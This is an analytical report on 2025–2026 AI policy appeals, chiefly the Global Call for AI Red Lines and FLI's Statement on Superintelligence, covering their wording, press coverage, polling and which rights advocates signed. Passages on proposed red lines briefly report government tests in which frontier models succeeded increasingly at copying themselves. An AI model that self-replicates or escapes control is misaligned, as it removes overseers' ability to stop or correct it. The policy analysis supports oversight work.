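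Both of the post's bans have awkward consequences. As worded, the ban on mimicry would apply to an obvious parody, or to an actor who licenses a clone of her own voice. The ban on claiming to be human would stop a chatbot from playing a human character for an adult who had asked for one. The FAQ's rule allows all of these if they are disclosed, and governments would probably accept it more easily because it is close to European law. But it does not protect a person whose voice someone clones openly.

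The post also includes two bans on surveillance. Governments and companies may not use AI for mass surveillance in public spaces, and AI agents must refuse to track neighbours or watch the street, whatever the user says. The rule for agents turns a demand from rights groups into a design requirement that developers can test. It could work for a system that takes instructions in ordinary language, but a face-matching program only compares images and cannot tell why someone wants a match.

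### How reporters described the examples

Several reports on the launch did not clearly distinguish the text from the FAQ. AFP accurately attributed the examples to "those behind the campaign" but described red lines only as bans on uses and listed "impersonating people" among them. A reader would probably take that to mean deepfakes of particular individuals, which the FAQ doesn't mention under impersonation. Infocom described the disclosure rule correctly but presented the examples as the proposed red lines of an appeal by more than 200 eminent people, without noting that the signatories might not agree with them.

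*'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance*, an excerpt from the trade publication Computerworld on the aggregator Briefly, quoted the FAQ on self-replication and on the "three pillars" of a future treaty but presented the words as part of the call.

Other outlets were more careful. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* stated that the signatories had not said what the red lines should be. For specific lines, it referred readers to the earlier statement by scientists, which many of the same people had signed. *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview by the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, explained that the campaign offered examples to guide discussion, including social scoring and mass surveillance, rather than a definitive list. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments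 to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocked the vagueness and summed up the appeal as "Let's just agree to something. Anything."

These mistakes could only have affected the hundred or so people who signed after the launch, some of whom may have read in the news that the appeal was against mass surveillance.

### Why the organisers left out extinction and specific lines

The organisers hesitated for a long time over whether to use the word "extinction". Segerie wrote that including it "would have prevented most of the heads of state and organizations from signing". The organisers wanted as broad and influential a coalition as possible, and settled on the loss of meaningful human control. Segerie called this the precursor to most of the worst scenarios, including extinction. Early trials with signatories had suggested that policymakers found this idea more concrete.

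Segerie's claim is hard to check because nobody tried the other version. Mary Robinson and Juan Manuel Santos, two of the former presidents who signed, belong to The Elders, which had joined a letter on existential threats in 2024. This shows that some former leaders will accept such language, but Segerie's claim was about most of them. The organisers did touch on the subject in their press release, which quoted Stuart Russell, who wrote that highly capable AI could be the most significant event in human history and that world powers must ensure "it is not the last".

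Segerie gave a different reason for not naming any red line in the text. He wrote that doing so would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project" and that even the core team was too unsure about the wording. He thought some of the wordings they considered would have done more harm than good. A small group of allies couldn't settle on a sentence in seven months, so governments were unlikely to find it easy in the fifteen months the appeal gave them. His admission also undermines the FAQ's claim that red lines are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree".

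Segerie wrote about heads of state, organisations and policymakers, and didn't mention rights advocates in either explanation. His account therefore doesn't directly support the idea that the organisers mentioned human rights to attract people who campaign on them, though it doesn't rule that out.

### The objections on LessWrong

Segerie posted the appeal on LessWrong on launch day, and it received 27 comments. One commenter, who had known about the project beforehand, was pleased that the organisers had left the red lines open, which they saw as the AI safety camp collaborating with other factions instead of lecturing them. Others were disappointed that the text didn't mention extinction. Segerie's explanation persuaded at least one reader, and another argued that talk of extinction distracts laypeople from the more important question of control.

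His answer is reasonable as a tactic, but he went too far in adding that no statement with such broad support had ever explained the risks so directly. The 2023 extinction statement was much blunter about the outcome, although it gave no cause. The Global Call does give a cause, but a newcomer could read its warning about human control as a warning about unreliable software.

Another commenter asked why superintelligence wasn't among the examples, since bans on weapons or self-replication might not restrain a system far more capable than people. Segerie replied that the ban on self-improvement was there to stop the precursors of superintelligence, but its wording is too weak to do that. In September 2026 he noted in *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform* that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. That share could rise to 100 per cent without crossing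 the red line, as long as somebody at the company authorised it. Segerie also suggested stricter alternatives, including a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. He took this one from what he called a letter from the Vatican, and the Future of Life Institute's Statement has nearly the same condition.

The most persistent critic was a user called habryka, who was glad about the project overall but wrote that "none of these lines seem very red to me". He cited a demand by António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, that AI should never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Habryka argued that current models already help a little, so the world had crossed that line, and enforcing it would mean banning all AI development at once. Segerie replied that the proposal was Guterres's, not the campaign's, and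 pointed him to the FAQ. Habryka thought the examples there "just sound like generic targets for AI regulation".

Segerie replied that the signatories wanted an international agreement with hard prohibitions, enforcement and a deadline, which was "far from generic". He was right that few proposals for regulation go that far, but he was describing the agreement's form, and habryka had asked about its content.

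Habryka's argument against Guterres also applies to the campaign's own example on self-replication. The OECD.AI post describes self-replication as one of the easier lines to define, because copying is an identifiable action. But the FAQ's example covers any system "capable of" it. When a commenter cited a research claim that frontier models had already copied themselves, Segerie accepted that they could do so in principle, but said they could not yet do it at full scale on the internet. In 2026 he cited British government tests in which the success rate on self-replication rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Somebody has to decide what success rate makes a system "capable", and the organisers gave no figure.

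Segerie thought the figure could be arbitrary. In the nuclear and aerospace industries, he wrote, the limit is something like a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and having a limit matters more than whether it has an extra zero. A technical body could set the numbers for AI later and update them. He gave one of OpenAI's thresholds as an example of an already precise line. A model crosses it if it can produce a new generation of models in about four weeks, a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI said it would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Segerie later called this threshold inadequate too.

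This answer works well for dangers that people can measure, but much less well for mass surveillance, where people disagree about what counts as "mass" and which exceptions the police should have. Segerie also argued that political agreement normally comes first, and pointed out that the European Union passed the AI Act before anyone had defined every technical threshold. But because the Act names the practices it prohibits, it is a precedent for setting thresholds later, not for leaving open what to ban.

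Habryka eventually wrote that he was much less confident the project had been good, and accused the organisers of "making a bunch of tactical conflations". Segerie asked for examples. Habryka had already given something like one when he complained about the attention to autonomous weapons. He thought they had very little to do with catastrophic risk and that focusing on them could mislead people about where the danger lies. He could have objected to the surveillance example on the same grounds. An appeal that mixes catastrophic risks with other harms may lose some goodwill in the AI safety camp, though Habryka is only one member.

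The charge of conflation is partly fair. A ban on what governments do to their citizens and a ban on software that copies itself would need different inspectors and probably different treaties, but the organisers asked for both under one name. They did list uses and behaviours separately, so they weren't hiding the difference. Segerie's own defence, that the FAQ "makes it pretty clear what people are signing on for", was weaker because the FAQ opens with a disclaimer that signatories may not agree with it.

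In the same comment, Segerie argued that 300 media mentions of Nobel laureates wanting global AI regulation were already "pretty good", even if the policy never came about. This rather supports habryka, because the message Segerie thought had reached the public was generic.

### What the organisers added by July 2026

By July 2026 the FAQ of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had ten examples, but the signed text had not changed. The organisers had expanded the cyber example to cover tools that let novices steal credentials on a mass scale, fully autonomous attacks on well-defended infrastructure, and systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

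One of the two new examples, children's safety, uses the language of rights more openly than any other. It would prohibit AI systems from generating child sexual abuse material and from facilitating hidden or manipulative interactions with minors. The organisers also want child-rights impact assessments before the release of any AI system meant for children, and continuous monitoring afterwards. Assessments and monitoring are ordinary regulatory duties, and they fit badly with the organisers' definition of a red line as a prohibition under any circumstances.

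The other addition is "large-scale superhuman persuasion". To cross this line, an AI system must be demonstrably more persuasive than human experts, and someone must be using it to manipulate large populations, for instance with personalised disinformation before an election. A government that flooded an election with crude AI propaganda would meet only the second condition and so wouldn't cross the line, although the result might well be the "widespread disinformation" mentioned in the signed text.

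The organisers also changed the historical precedents they cited. After the launch, a commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention contained no means of verification and that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. Segerie promised to see whether he could add a caveat. In the July version, the organisers still cited the convention without a caveat as proof that hostile states can cooperate, but they added the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

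The new examples in the FAQ at least touch on disinformation and the manipulation of children, which the signatories had named from the beginning. Mass unemployment still has no red line, perhaps because it is hard to say which use of AI a government would have to ban to prevent it.

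## How the Statement on Superintelligence joined civil liberties to extinction

A month after the Global Call's launch, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a much shorter text that did mention extinction. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* lists harms, beginning with people's economic obsolescence and ending with their extinction. The demand that follows, for a prohibition on superintelligence, mentions none of these harms.

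### The preamble and the demand, clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute opened the preamble with praise for "innovative AI tools", which may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". It distinguished these tools from superintelligence, which many leading companies have "the stated goal" of building in the coming decade. A person who uses a chatbot at work every day can therefore sign without being inconsistent. Several signatories drew the same distinction in the launch release. For example, Hardin quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and preferred controllable tools that help people today.

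The first harms listed in the Statement are "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment". Obsolescence is worse than the mass unemployment that the Global Call warns of, because unemployed people can hope to be hired again. Disempowerment could mean that workers lose bargaining power or that machines take over decisions from humanity as a whole.

The statement next lists "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control". FLI didn't specify who would cause these losses. A government with a superintelligence could strip its citizens of their civil liberties, while a superintelligence that nobody could stop would take control away from the government too. Privacy campaigners mostly fear the first and AI safety researchers the second, and the phrase covers both. In the release, Hardin wrote "human control" instead of "control", which is closer to the second meaning.

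"National security risks" is just as open to interpretation. It could mean a rival power building superintelligence first, which is usually an argument for going faster. Extinction comes last, and FLI hedged it twice, as "even potential human extinction".

FLI wrote that the companies' goal "has raised concerns" but didn't say who has them or whether they are justified, so a reader who thinks extinction is a fantasy can still accept the sentence as true. The wording also ties every harm to superintelligence, so it doesn't cover a loss of civil liberties caused by an ordinary face-matching program.

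The demand's two conditions, scientific consensus on safety and control and strong public buy-in, address extinction and loss of control much better than they address civil liberties. If researchers learned how to build a superintelligence that reliably obeyed a government, the first condition would no longer prevent its development, even though the government could use it for extremely effective surveillance. Only the requirement for public support could still prevent development, and majorities often accept surveillance of other people.

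The prohibition would protect civil liberties while it lasted, since nobody could use superintelligence to spy on people before it was built. But once scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely, rights advocates who had signed to protect those liberties would have to hope that the public shared their objections.

### The Vatican appeal of September 2025

The first condition had appeared almost word for word nearly six weeks earlier. On 12 September in Rome, a group of experts presented *Fraternity in the age of AI*, an appeal to Pope Leo XIV, world leaders and "all People of Good Will". It asked that nobody develop superintelligence before "there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and FLI's demand contains the same phrase.

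The second condition changed more. The Vatican group wanted "clear and broad public consent", and FLI replaced this with "strong public buy-in". Buy-in is arguably weaker, since people can be talked into supporting a decision that someone else has already made.

It is fairly safe to infer that FLI borrowed from the Vatican appeal, though it does not credit the appeal on the Statement's website or in the launch release. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025), an unofficial copy of the appeal, lists FLI's president, Max Tegmark, among the drafters. It also lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Harari, the Vatican's AI adviser Paolo Benanti and the musician will.i.am, all of whom signed the Statement in October.

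The idea may have originated with Tegmark, FLI's president. McLellan reported in the *Irish Catholic* that at a Vatican forum in October 2024, Tegmark urged the Church to advocate a pause in developing superintelligence until somebody worked out how to control it. If so, FLI adopted from Rome a condition that Tegmark had proposed there himself.

The Vatican's Fratelli Tutti Foundation started the project after Pope Leo's election, and it took about 100 days. Ernesto Belisario, one of the drafters, described the work in *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025), published in his newsletter, LeggeZero. After several online meetings, the group met in the Vatican and went through the document line by line, in discussions that were "at times heated". They cut adjectives, argued over commas and debated what "superintelligence" meant. The organisers had invited people from different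 countries and disciplines, including Nnenna Nwakanma, a Nigerian digital rights activist, and Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin who studies how AI discriminates against minorities.

The harms listed in the appeal reflect that mixture. It first states that AI is already widening inequality, concentrating power and damaging the environment. It then lists serious risks, citing the *International Scientific Report on AI Safety*: lost jobs, less individual freedom, manipulation and disinformation, "power warfare", mass surveillance, environmental damage and threats to people's welfare. It mentions neither human extinction nor engineered pandemics.

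Unlike FLI, the Vatican group also made demands about present harms. Its appeal has eleven principles, and the superintelligence clause is only part of the second, which requires AI to remain a tool under human control. Under another principle, nobody should use AI for coercion, social scoring or "unwarranted mass surveillance". That wording leaves a large exception, because any government will think its own surveillance warranted. The unofficial copy omits "unwarranted", which makes the principle considerably stricter than the version the group presented. The drafters also opposed legal rights for AI systems and wanted people to have a right to live free of AI. A binding treaty and an independent body with enforcement powers would uphold these principles.

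Birhane's response shows that a critic of present harms could support a text with a clause on superintelligence. In Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025), she spoke of "confronting ugly realities", including governments and big technology companies using AI to "power genocide and enable mass surveillance". She called the declaration "an important move" towards a better future. She didn't mention superintelligence, and the declaration, which she had helped write, contained ten other principles, so her support can't be attributed to that clause.

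Maria Ressa endorsed the appeal soon after its publication and launched the Global Call nine days later. The three texts therefore shared some prominent supporters, although they differ considerably in content.

| | Vatican appeal | Global Call, signed text | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom and rights | Individual freedoms, dignity, fundamental rights | "Systematic human rights violations" | "Freedom, civil liberties, dignity" |
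| Mass surveillance | Named, with a principle against it | Not named | Not named |
| Work | Job displacement | Mass unemployment | "Economic obsolescence" |
| Engineered pandemics | Not named | Named | Not named |
| Extinction | Not named | Not named | Named, in the preamble |
| Demand on superintelligence | Ban until two conditions are met | None | Ban until two conditions are met |

FLI kept the Vatican group's rule on superintelligence but dropped its rule on surveillance. It put what remained of the group's concern for freedom and dignity in the preamble.

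AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) described the Statement as an echo of the Global Call, but the two organisers sought support in different ways. The Global Call's organisers left out extinction to win over heads of state, and let governments choose the prohibitions. FLI chose the prohibition itself but didn't require signatories to agree with its reasons. This made it less risky for FLI to mention extinction, because a politician who disliked the word could point out that it wasn't in the sentence they had signed.

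### Why "freedom" and "dignity" appeal to different people

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted a coalition that crossed political and religious lines. In Hardin's release, FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said the companies' race conflicted with the public's wishes, scientists' views on safety and religious leaders' moral judgement. FLI later asked in its newsletter who would have predicted that Steve Bannon and Susan Rice would sign the same letter. FLI does not explain in the release or on the Statement's website how it chose the preamble's wording, but some of it suits that coalition very well.

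Dignity has been a foundation of human rights law since the Universal Declaration of 1948, and it is also a religious idea. In May 2026, Pope Leo opened his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, with a choice between a new Tower of Babel and a world "where the dignity of every person is safeguarded".

In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Benanti, a Franciscan friar, used the same idea to reach conclusions that would please both camps. He argued that human intelligence includes wisdom and moral reasoning, qualities of the soul that no computation can have, so an AI must never become humanity's master. He also condemned social scoring and unwarranted mass surveillance, and rejected any system that reduces a human being to "a data point to be managed, scored, or discarded". A privacy campaigner could agree with these objections without accepting his argument about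 the soul.

Tegmark had been using religious language too. In September he told Religion News Service that AI should be "our tool, not our master" (*Pope Leo urges 'covenant of humanity'*, 2025). He said he would be delighted if the pope wrote an encyclical warning against a "strange digital God created by atheists from San Francisco". AI safety researchers share this worry about control but usually write about it in very different language.

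The evangelical signatories also gave moral reasons. Walter Kim objected to a race without "morally informed parameters", and Johnnie Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral".

American conservatives and civil libertarians can both use the word "freedom" because it does not specify who threatens it. A conservative may think first of unaccountable technology companies. O'Brien (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, described the Statement as "squarely aimed at tech giants" such as Google, OpenAI and Meta. A civil liberties lawyer may think first of the police. "Civil liberties" is also a familiar phrase on both sides of American politics, whereas "human rights", which FLI avoided in the Statement, is the language of the United Nations. This may be why FLI chose "civil liberties", but Hardin quoted neither of the conservative broadcasters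 Bannon and Glenn Beck, so the release is no evidence that the phrase persuaded them.

In its coverage of the statement, Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, quoted the full list of harms, including the loss of civil liberties. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* used only the last item, human extinction.

The signatories' comments give little reason to think that civil liberties drew them in. Nobody Hardin quoted mentioned civil liberties or surveillance. Mary Robinson did mention human rights, but as something that AI could "advance". She objected that the pursuit of superintelligence threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt came closest to complaining about existing products, asking whether AI also needs to "imitate humans, groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies".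 He claimed that this is what the companies really mean by superintelligence, but FLI defined the term differently.

However, FLI may not have put civil liberties in the preamble as bait. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the usual reasons for opposing a race to superintelligence as "uncontrollable", "1984", "disempowerment" and "extinction". "1984" presumably refers to George Orwell's novel about a state that watches everyone. The post is by someone who had personally invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign the Statement, though none did. People who promoted the Statement evidently already feared surveillance by a tyrannical state, even if it wasn't the fear they talked about most.

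### The poll released with the Statement

FLI commissioned a poll to show that the public agreed. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October and reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The margin of error is ±2.2 percentage points.

Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" that would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", for example by making scientific discoveries beyond human researchers and designing better AI systems. They then read that many researchers believe it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description ended with supporters' argument that superhuman AI would bring enormous benefits and critics' warnings of extreme risks. This is reasonably balanced, although the short timeline would probably make most people more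 cautious.

Bryson Gillette then sorted the respondents into three groups by how they thought superhuman AI should be developed:

- 64 per cent were "not bought in". They thought that nobody should ever develop it (30 per cent of all respondents), or only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe.
- 16 per cent were "bought in", and would leave development to normal business processes or have it happen as quickly as possible.
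- 16 per cent were "ambiguous".

In the release, Hardin described the 64 per cent as people who wanted to wait for "scientific agreement" that superintelligence is safe and controllable. Nearly half of them opposed ever developing it, and Bryson Gillette summarized the other answer in terms of confirmed safety, not agreement among scientists. Hardin's wording made the result sound closer to the Statement than it was.

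Tegmark used the poll more loosely. He said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5 per cent had chosen "as quickly as possible". But the other 95 per cent include everyone who was ambivalent or unsure, and the roughly 11 per cent of respondents who were content with normal business processes, and some of those people may not mind a race.

The main finding is still believable, because another pollster got a similar result with a milder question. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67 per cent of 1,509 American adults favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", while 16 per cent were opposed. Verasight paid for the survey itself and ran it in the summer, before either appeal.

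The FLI poll is much less useful for finding out which harms worry people. Respondents rated six risks of superhuman AI as reasons not to develop it. Extinction and AI that becomes impossible to control each got 66 per cent, concentration of power got 65 and the transformation of human society and values got 61. Surveillance appeared only in the questions about expert-level AI, where the firm combined it with automated weapons in an item that also got 61 per cent. Civil liberties weren't on either list. Nearly every danger scored between 59 and 66 per cent, so respondents were probably expressing a general unease. They also rated the benefits highly, and 67 per cent thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to build superhuman AI.

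The organisers, the Future of Life Institute, concluded in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that the strongest reasons involved extinction or enfeeblement and the concentration of power. A March 2025 YouGov poll cited on the same page separates these much more clearly: 74 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies, and 37 per cent that it could end the human race. If those figures are right, an appeal about extinction alone would have missed many potential supporters.

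The poll supports FLI's claim to have reached beyond one party. Respondents who were unconvinced had much the same political views as American adults overall, while the enthusiasts were disproportionately Republican.

### Present surveillance

Even if every government adopted the Statement, police could still scan crowds with facial recognition. AI ethics critics had complained for years that appeals about future AI neglect such practices. In 2023 Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said the focus on hypothetical risks in FLI's pause letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" (AI Now Institute, *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*). Stanford Critical AI's *Stanford, are you awake?* argues more generally that funding from AI companies and effective altruist groups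 draws attention to superintelligence and away from mass surveillance, militarisation and harm to children.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and calls the whole argument about existential risk an "ideological distraction" from surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour. On this view, the Statement's preamble would be worse than the 2023 extinction statement, because FLI invokes civil liberties but asks for nothing that would protect them from today's companies and police forces.

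An appeal against superintelligence needn't also address surveillance. FLI never presented the prohibition as a remedy for surveillance, and signatories are free to campaign against both. The Vatican group included a rule on each, so FLI chose to leave out a rule on surveillance, though that may have been sensible. The Vatican text is more than ten times as long as the Statement and includes environmental limits and a ban on AI monopolies. Each extra demand gives somebody a reason not to sign, and it is hard to imagine Bannon and Rice agreeing on all eleven of the Vatican text's principles.

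Newport, a sceptic, gives a better reply in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, arguing that present harms from large language models are avoidable "side effects of reckless experiments motivated by the pursuit of superintelligence". If companies gave up the pursuit, they could concentrate on useful products. Opposing the race would then help people now, even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. The argument applies to chatbots that companies rush to market, but not to facial recognition, which police forces buy for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

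### Whether superintelligence is too speculative to ban

*Humanity in the Age of AI* also describes the models of November 2025 as "narrow, statistically trained artefacts" that lack the properties a catastrophe would require. By September 2026, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's own AI research, which makes "narrow" harder to defend.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the Statement, pointed out that its loudest opponents thought superintelligence was years away. If they are right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development for the next few years, so they had little to lose.

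This answers companies and their allies well, but not the ethics camp, whose objection is more about attention and hype than lost products. In a position paper, AlgorithmWatch criticised leading proponents of AI for treating superintelligence as inevitable, and quoted Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI knew how to build artificial general intelligence. FLI's preamble relied on such claims when it cited the companies' "stated goal". A campaign against superintelligence has to persuade people that it is possible, which is also what the companies want investors to believe.

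### A ban without a mechanism

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made the most damaging criticism, objecting on grounds of freedom. He called the Statement silly and counterproductive. According to Mowshowitz, he argued that any practical version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign", because only a global organisation with essentially unchecked power could enforce it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

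Ball argues that an authority able to stop superintelligence everywhere would have to know what was happening in every large data centre, and perhaps what researchers were doing elsewhere. People could then lose some of the freedom and civil liberties that FLI had listed in the preamble among the reasons for a ban.

Defending the Statement, the blogger Scott Alexander said that people can declare a shared aim first and work out plans afterwards, and he questioned why enforcement would have to take the form Ball imagined. Another defender said that governments already ban unsafe technologies without such central power. Tegmark compared the Statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters called for a ban before they had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. He was right, because an inspector can recognise a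 child in a factory, but nobody has agreed how to recognise a superintelligence before it exists. He and Tegmark later debated the subject at length in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*.

The statement was vague enough that its signatories read it differently. Another signatory, unlike Russell, described it in Asia Times as a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban".

Ball said he would have kept quiet if the text had simply read "we shouldn't do this ever". The safety condition bothered him more because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, had assumed the drafters included the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

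The condition about public support could be too hard or too easy to meet. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever satisfied both conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to stop AI more or less forever. But FLI didn't specify who would measure public support or what would count as strong support, so a company with a large enough advertising budget might try to produce it. Kokotajlo remembered colleagues at OpenAI saying that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would be angry and not let them build it.

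## Which rights advocates signed, and whether the lists were the reason

About a dozen of the roughly 740 people who signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines were rights advocates. The largest rights organisations did not sign. The Statement on Superintelligence seems to have attracted even fewer advocates, although its preamble mentions freedom, civil liberties and dignity. Hardly any of these people gave a reason for signing in the organisers' material, so the effect of the mixed lists of risks has to be judged by comparing letters and checking what the same people had signed before.

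### The count

In this count, rights advocates are people who lead or work for a rights group, or who are best known for such work. Academics who study privacy or discrimination count only if they have also held a rights post, and regulators and politicians count only if they also run a rights group.

In May 2026, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* listed about 680 people, in addition to the 65 featured on the campaign's front page. The combined total is more than twice the "300+ prominent figures" the organisers advertise. About 450 of these people were not among the initial signatories, and they include undergraduates, schoolteachers and an excavator operator. Many more people therefore seem to have joined after the launch than the headline totals suggest, and some may have relied on news reports that misdescribed the appeal.

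| Appeal | Names examined | Clear rights advocates | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No full count (more than 30,000 signatures) | At least 1 | Not counted |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | First 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Global Call, September 2025 | About 740 | 11 | About 10 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 25 in the launch release | 0 | 3 |

The privacy campaigner Marc Rotenberg is the one clear rights advocate on the pause letter. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, is the borderline case on the extinction statement, where he is among the first 50 names that the Center for AI Safety displays. The count for the Statement on Superintelligence is a minimum, because it covers only the 25 people from outside the Future of Life Institute (FLI) whom Hardin named at launch.

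These totals aren't comparable because the lists differ so much in length. A fairer comparison is between the people each set of organisers chose to display. Rights advocates make up five of the 65 people on the Global Call's front page, or six with Mary Robinson. There are none among the extinction statement's first 50, and no clear cases among the 25 in FLI's release.

This weakens the idea that listing rights harms beside catastrophic ones attracts rights advocates. Both 2025 appeals do this, but only the Global Call is known to have had several signatories who work on rights. If mentioning rights harms were enough, the Statement should have drawn more rights advocates than the extinction statement, which doesn't mention rights. FLI may have had more of them among its hundreds of other named supporters, but it wanted to show how broad its coalition was and would probably have mentioned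 the head of a well-known rights group if one had signed.

The two appeals differ in other ways that might explain the gap. The Global Call's signatories endorsed the sentence about human rights violations, whereas FLI put civil liberties in a preamble that nobody had to endorse. The Global Call also asked for an international agreement and launched at the United Nations, where human rights groups already do much of their work. With so few people involved, one organiser recruiting rights advocates they knew could account for the whole difference.

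The count also depends heavily on job titles. It would miss a Google engineer who volunteers for a privacy group, and it includes people who may have signed without thinking of their employer's cause.

### Who signed the Global Call

Five of the eleven clear cases are on the front page of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*: Thibaut Bruttin of Reporters Without Borders, Maria Ressa, Rotenberg, Beeban Kidron and Gbenga Sesan. Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, founded and chairs the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online. Sesan runs Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights organisation. Rotenberg founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which presses governments to base AI policy on fundamental rights.

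The other six are in the longer list. Merve Hickok is president of Rotenberg's centre, and Bridgette Ndlovu works for Sesan at Paradigm Initiative. Courtney Radsch directs the Center for Journalism and Liberty in the United States, Edetaen Ojo heads Media Rights Agenda in Nigeria, and Alfredo Velazco runs an Ecuadorian group for the rights of internet users. Joe Cannataci, a professor at Groningen, was the UN's special rapporteur on privacy. Two of the groups had two signatories each, so these weren't eleven independent decisions.

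Ressa is the least clear case of the eleven because she runs a news business, but she is included because she received the Nobel Peace Prize for defending freedom of expression and has campaigned for it ever since. A stricter definition might exclude her and Cannataci, while a broader one would add Robinson, Guido Scorza of the Italian data protection authority, several people who work on children's online safety, and the co-founder of Exile Hub, which supports journalists and activists from Myanmar. The broader definition would bring the total to about 20, still less than 3 per cent of the people who signed.

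Some well-known members of the AI ethics camp are also relevant, though they don't count as rights advocates. Kate Crawford signed the Global Call. She co-founded the AI Now Institute, whose managing director had criticised the 2023 pause letter as a distraction. Timnit Gebru, another critic of that letter, is not on the list. Neither are Abeba Birhane and Nnenna Nwakanma, who had helped write the Vatican appeal earlier the same month. That appeal contained an explicit rule against unwarranted mass surveillance, which the Global Call's signed text lacks. Birhane and Nwakanma may have stayed off the list because of that omission, but they may equally have missed the invitation or never received one.

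Four of the about 100 signatory organisations are clearly rights groups. They are Paradigm Initiative, the Thailand-based human rights group Manushya Foundation, the Brazilian digital rights group LAPIN, and the Center for Digital Democracy, which works on privacy in the United States. ChildSafeNet, the Safe AI for Children Alliance and the International Network Against Cyber Hate are borderline. At least 20 of the organisations work on AI safety or existential risk, including PauseAI and the Center for AI Safety.

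Three of the four rights groups are in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The two camps have quarrelled mostly in the United States and Europe, and a group in Lagos or Brasília has less reason to care about the insults exchanged over the pause letter. A global treaty may also appeal more to people whose governments have little power over American companies. Three groups are too few to establish either explanation.

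### The organisations that stayed away

In July 2026 the organisations listed on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* did not include Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Access Now, European Digital Rights (EDRi), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Privacy International or AlgorithmWatch. At least five of these eight groups had backed EDRi's 2021 letter demanding red lines, so those groups can't have objected to the phrase. About 60 groups backed that letter, while four rights groups joined the Global Call.

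Bruttin, Kidron, Rotenberg and Hickok all signed with their job titles, but Reporters Without Borders, 5Rights and the Center for AI and Digital Policy are also missing from the list of organisations. The campaign has separate routes for individuals and organisations, so Bruttin's signature doesn't commit Reporters Without Borders. Some of the absences may be procedural, since a director can sign a letter quickly, while a large organisation may need its policy staff, lawyers or board to approve the text.

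A group's absence from the signatories doesn't show that it refused to sign, because neither campaign says which groups it approached. Human Rights Watch, for example, evidently doesn't object in principle to sharing a cause with AI safety researchers, since both want a ban on autonomous weapons.

AlgorithmWatch has given the most detailed account of why a rights group might not sign. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp don't discuss either appeal, but they name FLI and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, as examples of the influence they object to. Much of the same text appears in AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), published the month the Global Call launched.

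Müller and Spielkamp mainly object to a calculation that multiplies even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, so that no harm to anyone alive today can matter as much. This conflicts with most accounts of rights, on which benefits to others can't cancel out a violation of one person's basic rights. They conclude that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while this calculation is the dominant way of setting priorities. In their view, adding human rights violations to a list of catastrophes would change little, since the people who wrote the list would still put extinction first whenever they had to choose.

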